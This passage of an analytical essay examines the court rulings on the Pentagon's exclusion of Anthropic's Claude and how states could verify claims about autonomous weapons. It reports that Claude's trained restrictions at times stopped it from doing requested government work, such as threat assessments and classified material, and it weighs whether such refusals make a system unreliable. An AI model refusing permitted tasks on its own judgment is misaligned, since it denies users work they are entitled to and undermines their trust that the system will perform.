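She also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. In his announcement, Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written in his memorandum that the company's conduct in the press raised the risk. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as hostile, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Government agencies later discussed working with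 Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

Some of this conduct is less contradictory than Lin suggests. An official can think a product essential and still worry about depending on its supplier, so the threat to use the Defense Production Act was consistent with a real concern about control. It is much harder to explain why an official who feared deliberate poisoning by the supplier would want a new contract with it.

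The ruling struck down the section 3252 designation, the President's order as the agencies had applied it, and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. It did not require DoD to use Claude, and Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier through ordinary purchasing. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had violated the separation of powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

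In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that DoD had acted lawfully under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk.

Anthropic openly acknowledges that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority started from this fact. Some refusals are specific, such as declining to help make biological or nuclear weapons. Others follow from a set of principles, which the company calls a constitution, that Claude learns to balance against being helpful. Katsas concluded that this training counts as manipulating how the product works. According to RedState, he saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought its motives made no difference.

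That conclusion depends on the meaning of "manipulate". The word often implies underhand conduct, and Anthropic argued that it does here because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute. The majority gave it the neutral meaning "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The judges also noted that section 4713 covers "any person", while section 3252 is limited to an adversary. On their reading, the two rulings are compatible.

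The court relied on two kinds of evidence that Claude might not perform. First, its restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. These tasks involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Second, the dispute about the overseas operation had left DoD unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

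By this stage the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the majority's ruling did not depend on that claim. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government, had made a similar argument. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger operations even if the vendor never intends sabotage.

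The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. DoD could therefore remove Claude everywhere without first reviewing each system to see whether a refusal would matter. Katsas treated balancing such risks as the Secretary's responsibility. Krumins and Ligon (2026) quote this passage in their history of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

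On the constitutional claims, the D.C. Circuit found that DoD had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It concluded that DoD had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that DoD considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulating AI.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had stretched the statute far beyond its purpose. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", MeriTalk reports.

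Her warning identifies a real difficulty with the neutral meaning of "manipulate". Every supplier arranges and controls how its product works, so nearly every supplier would fit the word. The remaining limits are that exclusion must be necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. If courts accept a Secretary's findings on both with little scrutiny, a supplier has little protection in a dispute about terms. The majority answers that Congress chose broad words and that commanders have to know whether a system will work. An open restriction, like a secret one, can stop a system at a critical moment.

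### Intent and effect

Lin asked whether there was reason to fear that Anthropic would secretly turn its product against the government, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether the company's deliberate choices could prevent the product from doing what DoD needed. Evidence about one question may be nearly useless for answering the other.

| Evidence | How Lin treated it | How the D.C. Circuit majority treated it |
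|---|---|---|
| Claude had refused government tasks | The recorded case involved an ordinary commercial model at a health agency, the company fixed it, and nobody suspected malice | The refusals showed that trained restrictions could stop government work |
| Anthropic questioned an operation | One remark, followed by no attempt to interfere | A reason to doubt that Claude would perform |
| Anthropic cannot reach deployed models | It removed the main basis for fearing sabotage | The company could still shape a model through training |
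| Anthropic criticised DoD in public | The main reason for the punishment | Not the reason for the exclusion |

The gun shows how the two questions can have different answers. Suppose its supplier trains the network never to fire at anything above the local hospital, tells the buyer and refuses to remove the limit. Nobody has sabotaged the gun, so section 3252 as Lin reads it would not apply. Section 4713 as the majority reads it could apply, because the limit might let a hostile drone through. If a hostile state's agent secretly trained the network to spare marked drones, both laws would cover the risk. If the network learned to spare them by accident, probably neither law would, since nobody meant to change how the gun works.

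The courts also disagreed on the First Amendment, as the last row of the table shows, and the difference in statutes does not explain this. Both had to decide why the government acted, and they reached different conclusions partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was judging the President's order and Hegseth's social media post as well as a formal designation, and the posts contain the most openly hostile language. But Hegseth made both formal designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, so one of the courts may have misjudged his motive.

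The courts also disagreed about the effect of skipped steps. Lin refused to assume that Hegseth would have made the same decision after a proper process. According to The Vanguard USA's account of the petition, the D.C. Circuit majority treated the procedural shortfalls in the case before it as harmless because earlier process "would not have affected" the decision. The majority's approach gives officials less reason to listen to a supplier before excluding it, when a misunderstanding about the technology is easiest to correct.

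### Would Claude have refused?

The rulings are in tension over whether Anthropic could enforce its restrictions on DoD. Lin found that the usage policy for DoD was purely a matter of contract and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". These can both be true, because Lin was describing what the company could do to a model already on DoD's computers, and Katsas what it could do beforehand. A test could have reduced the tension by measuring how often Claude Gov would refuse the work that DoD wanted from it, which the rulings leave open.

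The past refusals are weak evidence of that rate. The health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using a commercial model with stricter limits than Claude Gov. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the D.C. Circuit cited. Calculating a rate from a few refusals would also require the total number of requests Claude handled.

DoD could measure Claude's refusal rate by, for example, giving 600 past requests from one headquarters to the version of Claude Gov in use there. If it refused none, the upper bound on its refusal rate would be about 0.5%, as with the gun's 600 trials. If it refused 30, testers could read those requests to see what they had in common. Refusals are also easier to notice than wrong answers, because the user sees at once that the model has declined. An analyst summarising intercepted messages can then pass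 the refused ones to a different model, but there is no time to do this in a defensive weapon with two seconds to react.

This is a good argument for reviewing systems one at a time. Officials could remove Claude from any system where a refusal might lead to deaths and keep it for office work until they had a replacement. They could also test each new version before accepting it, since DoD decides when to deploy it.

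But such tests wouldn't answer all of DoD's concerns. Past requests can't represent an operation that nobody has planned yet, and a model trained on general principles may refuse an unfamiliar task for reasons its testers did not foresee. Even if Claude performed a prohibited task perfectly, DoD would be breaking its contract, and the supplier might decline to provide the next version. A department that doesn't want contractual limits on use has a sound reason to buy from someone else, but it needs far stronger evidence to call the supplier a saboteur, and Lin found that DoD had none.

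### The costs each side claimed

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cost it between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with DoD. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". It said that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts and that one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that members had lost contracts and might have to rebuild products that included Claude.

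The government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these little weight because she had suspended the measures on 26 March. Because of the suspension, nobody has observed the losses that Anthropic predicted. Anthropic's estimate assumes a ban on all business with defence contractors, so it would overstate the cost of the section 4713 exclusion alone.

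On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but described it as mainly financial. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how DoD obtains AI during an active conflict (quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). That comparison leaves out the harm to contractors who had to replace Claude, and the harm to DoD from losing a tool whose capabilities Hegseth himself had called "exquisite".

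### The cases since September

The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so contractors must keep Claude out of the DoD work it covers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the required notice, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on fair process, and that the majority ignored evidence of retaliation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes the related criticism that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

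On 18 November, the government asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, arguing that it raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive, which is a small sample.

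In California, the government had appealed against Lin's temporary March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin issued a permanent injunction after her August decision. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case as of 12 October. The government normally has 60 days to appeal against such a judgment, so the lack of action by then did not mean that it had accepted the result.

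## Allegations about another state's military AI

DoD could order its own staff to remove Claude, but no government can give such an order about another state's weapons. Suppose a technician flees a neighbouring state and reports that its border guns now fire, unsupervised, on any aircraft that crosses a certain line. Airliners fly close to that line every day. The neighbour holds the code, weights, test results and logs, and no contract obliges it to answer questions.

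The neighbour also has reason for secrecy even if its gun is properly supervised, because an attacker could exploit the gun's settings. Suppose a guilty state would refuse to answer 95% of the time and an innocent one 90%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so a refusal would raise the probability of guilt from 10% to 10.5%. A treaty that required inspections would make refusing more revealing. If an innocent state then refused 5% of the time and a guilty one 80%, the ratio would be 16, and a refusal would raise the probability from 10% to 64%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

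### The neutron readings of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres. American negotiators worried that the sealed canister of an SS-25 could hide an SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the negotiators argued that the two could be distinguished only by their number of nuclear warheads, three on the SS-20 and one on the SS-25.

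Warheads emit fast neutrons, and a missile with three warheads produces a different pattern from a missile with one. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors measured both types of missile at Soviet bases, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. On later visits to converted bases, inspectors measured the outside of each canister while both sides recorded the data. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened.

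This worked because the warheads produced the signal and nobody could switch it off. Inspectors didn't need to see a warhead's design, and an inspection took no more than 24 hours. But they counted warheads without identifying the missile, so an SS-20 with two warheads removed might have passed. The random opening of canisters helped to catch such missiles. If one of nine canisters at each base held one, inspectors would have an 11% chance of finding one on a single visit and a 69% chance over ten visits.

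### Why software has no equal

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no comparable physical measurement. They add that research into what happens inside neural networks can't yet provide evidence all experts would accept.

A border gun's behaviour is hard to verify because the only difference between a gun that waits for an officer's approval and one that fires by itself may be a setting. Both have the same barrel, camera and processor, and they may draw the same power. An officer can change the setting in seconds, before inspectors arrive or after they leave. Inspectors could record a hash of the software and check it on the next visit, but the hash would only identify the file, not show what the software does.

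Fujimoto and Benz are right that no outside measurement shows how a system will behave in general. Outsiders can still establish some specific facts about behaviour, a few of them physical.

### What outsiders can observe

If analysts recover an attack drone that has no radio receiver and no control cable, they know that no operator was steering it when it struck, though someone may have programmed the target's coordinates in advance. A drone with a receiver may still have attacked by itself, so the wreckage of the Kargu-2 in Libya didn't settle whether it had done so.

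Recovering a readable memory chip would be much more useful. If it held the weights, examiners could test the network on thousands of pictures of airliners, almost as they would test their own. But the owner may have encrypted the chip, and it would hold only the version used in the wrecked system.

During an exercise, observers can record when a gun's radar locks on to a target and when the gun fires. If the gap is always a fraction of a second, nobody is approving each shot after the lock. A ten-second gap is ambiguous because the software may be programmed to wait. A state that expects observers can also have its crews approve every shot during the exercise, even if they normally don't.

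Satellite pictures of a data centre show its size and something about its power supply, which helps analysts estimate how large a model it could train. Analysts can learn nothing about the guns from these pictures, because the guns' network might need only a few chips in an ordinary office.

Defectors and intercepted messages can provide the most direct evidence about an allegation. For example, an intercepted order to leave the guns in automatic mode overnight would be stronger evidence than any satellite picture. But a crew that blames the machine for a wrongful shot may be protecting itself, and a state that suspects someone is reading its messages can send false ones.

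### Inspection methods proposed for AI

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify agreements on AI, mostly to stop states from secretly training or running very large models. A working paper by Baker and colleagues, which had not been peer reviewed, covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers much of the same material.

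| Method | What it could confirm about scale | What it could confirm about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and filming data centres | How many chips a declared site has, and whether any leave | Nothing |
| Monitoring devices in or beside the chips | Whether the declared work accounts for the computing done | Which model a site ran, so that someone can test it |
| Secure facility for testing a model | Very little | How that model responds to the agreed tests |
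| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and undeclared training | Orders, settings and failed tests that they saw |
| Interviews | Whether staff accounts match the declared work | Whether staff agree about how a system is used |

Testing in the secure facility comes closest to answering officials' questions. Scher and Thiergart say it requires that inspectors have the right model, that neither side learn the other's secrets, and that the tests be good enough. To meet the first two conditions, they suggest a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. It could also check that the tested weights match the deployed ones. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state, and they think the science of testing models is at an early stage.

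Even a perfect facility would let inspectors check only part of the allegation about the border guns. They might find that the network recognises 2,990 of 3,000 airliners, but they would not learn whether anyone supervises the guns at night.

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews are both likely to be effective in detecting violations, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues' view fits a military unit better. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 2,000 people at a large AI developer know, the chance of at least one report that year is 86%, but if 30 people in a gun unit know, it is 3%. A soldier who reported to foreign inspectors would probably also be committing a serious crime.

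The monitoring devices need much more work, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until that work is done. They also warn that a state can comply with a technical rule without removing the danger that prompted the rule. For example, a limit on computing power would do nothing about the guns.

States that want to verify human control may do better to build part of it into the hardware. They could agree that power reaches a gun's firing circuit only while someone holds down a switch, and let inspectors trace the wiring on random visits. This would still be weaker evidence than the neutron readings, because a crew could tape the switch down after the inspectors left. The inspections would also show only that someone had to hold down the switch, not that the person had looked at the target.

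### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure for suspicions like the technician's. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries by June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. Routine inspections are cooperative and check what a state has declared, so they are poorly suited to finding what it has hidden.

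Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state concerned about another member's compliance can ask the OPCW's Executive Council to help clarify the situation. If that doesn't resolve the matter within 60 days, the state can request a special session of all members. It can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accused state can't refuse the inspection, but it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate how much inspectors see.

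Nobody has ever held a challenge inspection. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for one. Several reasons probably contribute:

- The accuser has to submit the information behind its concern, which may expose a source.
- The accused can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them in. With 12 hours' notice before that, it has five days to clean up.
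- If the inspectors find nothing, many governments will treat the accused as cleared.
- The accused can respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own secret sites.

On 14 April 2018 a coalition led by the United States bombed sites in Syria in response to a chemical attack at Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions its choice of one target. An inspection could have tested the case for bombing that target before the coalition destroyed it, and Syria's allies would have needed 31 votes on the council to block the inspection. But inspectors might have found nothing if Syria had used the delay to move the evidence, and an inspection could not by itself have deterred another attack.

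A similar inspection would be less useful for the border guns. Chemicals can leave traces that survive five days of cleaning, while a changed setting may leave only an entry in a log that the neighbour controls. Inspectors could still check physical facts, such as whether the firing circuit has a switch.

### What an accuser risks

A government that makes a false accusation will find it harder to persuade others next time, as the United States did after its claims about Iraq's weapons. A true accusation can also do harm by exposing its source. In April 1986 President Reagan publicly described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, and Libya could infer that Americans were reading its communications. If investigators published the technician's account of the border guns, one detail known to only five people could endanger a colleague who stayed behind.

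The accuser can sometimes replace a secret source with a public one. If a technician working as a secret source identifies a gun position, analysts can look for it in commercial satellite pictures and publish those instead. The pictures may confirm where the gun is but not who approves its shots, so the published case will often be weaker than the one based on the secret source.

### Responses open to a state that can't prove its case

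| Response | Example | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | Ask the neighbour who approves each shot | One specific detail that doesn't identify the source |
| Incident channel | Report that a gun's radar locked on to an airliner | A recorded event, with time and place |
| Public accusation | Publish the claim | Independent evidence that outsiders can check |
| Defensive countermeasure | Route airliners farther from the border | A credible report |
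| Hostile countermeasure | Impose sanctions or disable the guns | Strong evidence of the behaviour, and usually of a broken rule |

The threshold formula still applies, but the harm from acting on a false claim now includes retaliation, and the accuser may lose a source even if the accusation is true. Rerouting airliners does little harm by comparison, and the government can do it that night without proving anything to the neighbour. A private query also does little harm, although it warns the neighbour what to hide.

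A public accusation can take years to support. In 2020, OPCW investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

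In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's breach. If there was no breach, the responding state has itself broken the law. This is a particular problem for military AI because no general treaty requires a person to approve each shot. Even conclusive evidence that a state's border guns fire unsupervised might therefore not prove a breach, although evidence that one had shot down an airliner very likely would.

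### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but few details are public. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the talks. Five days later, the White House announced agreement on a "bilateral communication channel" and a continuing dialogue on "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

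Bessent said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If the channel works as Bessent described, it will help a government that wants to disclose an accident, but it may do little for one that suspects the other of concealing something.

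Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government first needs rules requiring its companies to report incidents, and that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Armed forces would have even more sensitive information to protect than companies, so they may be slower to report.

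The two governments also describe their understanding on military AI differently. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) refers only to keeping AI under human control.

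Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. An officer who switches on a border gun in the morning and goes home would meet the second requirement but not the first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors would need to know which kind of approval is required before they could design a test.

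The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No outcome was publicly known by early December.

For now, an allegation about a weapon may be better raised through the military channels, where officials already meet. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on unsafe encounters met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a memorandum about preventing accidents is progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.
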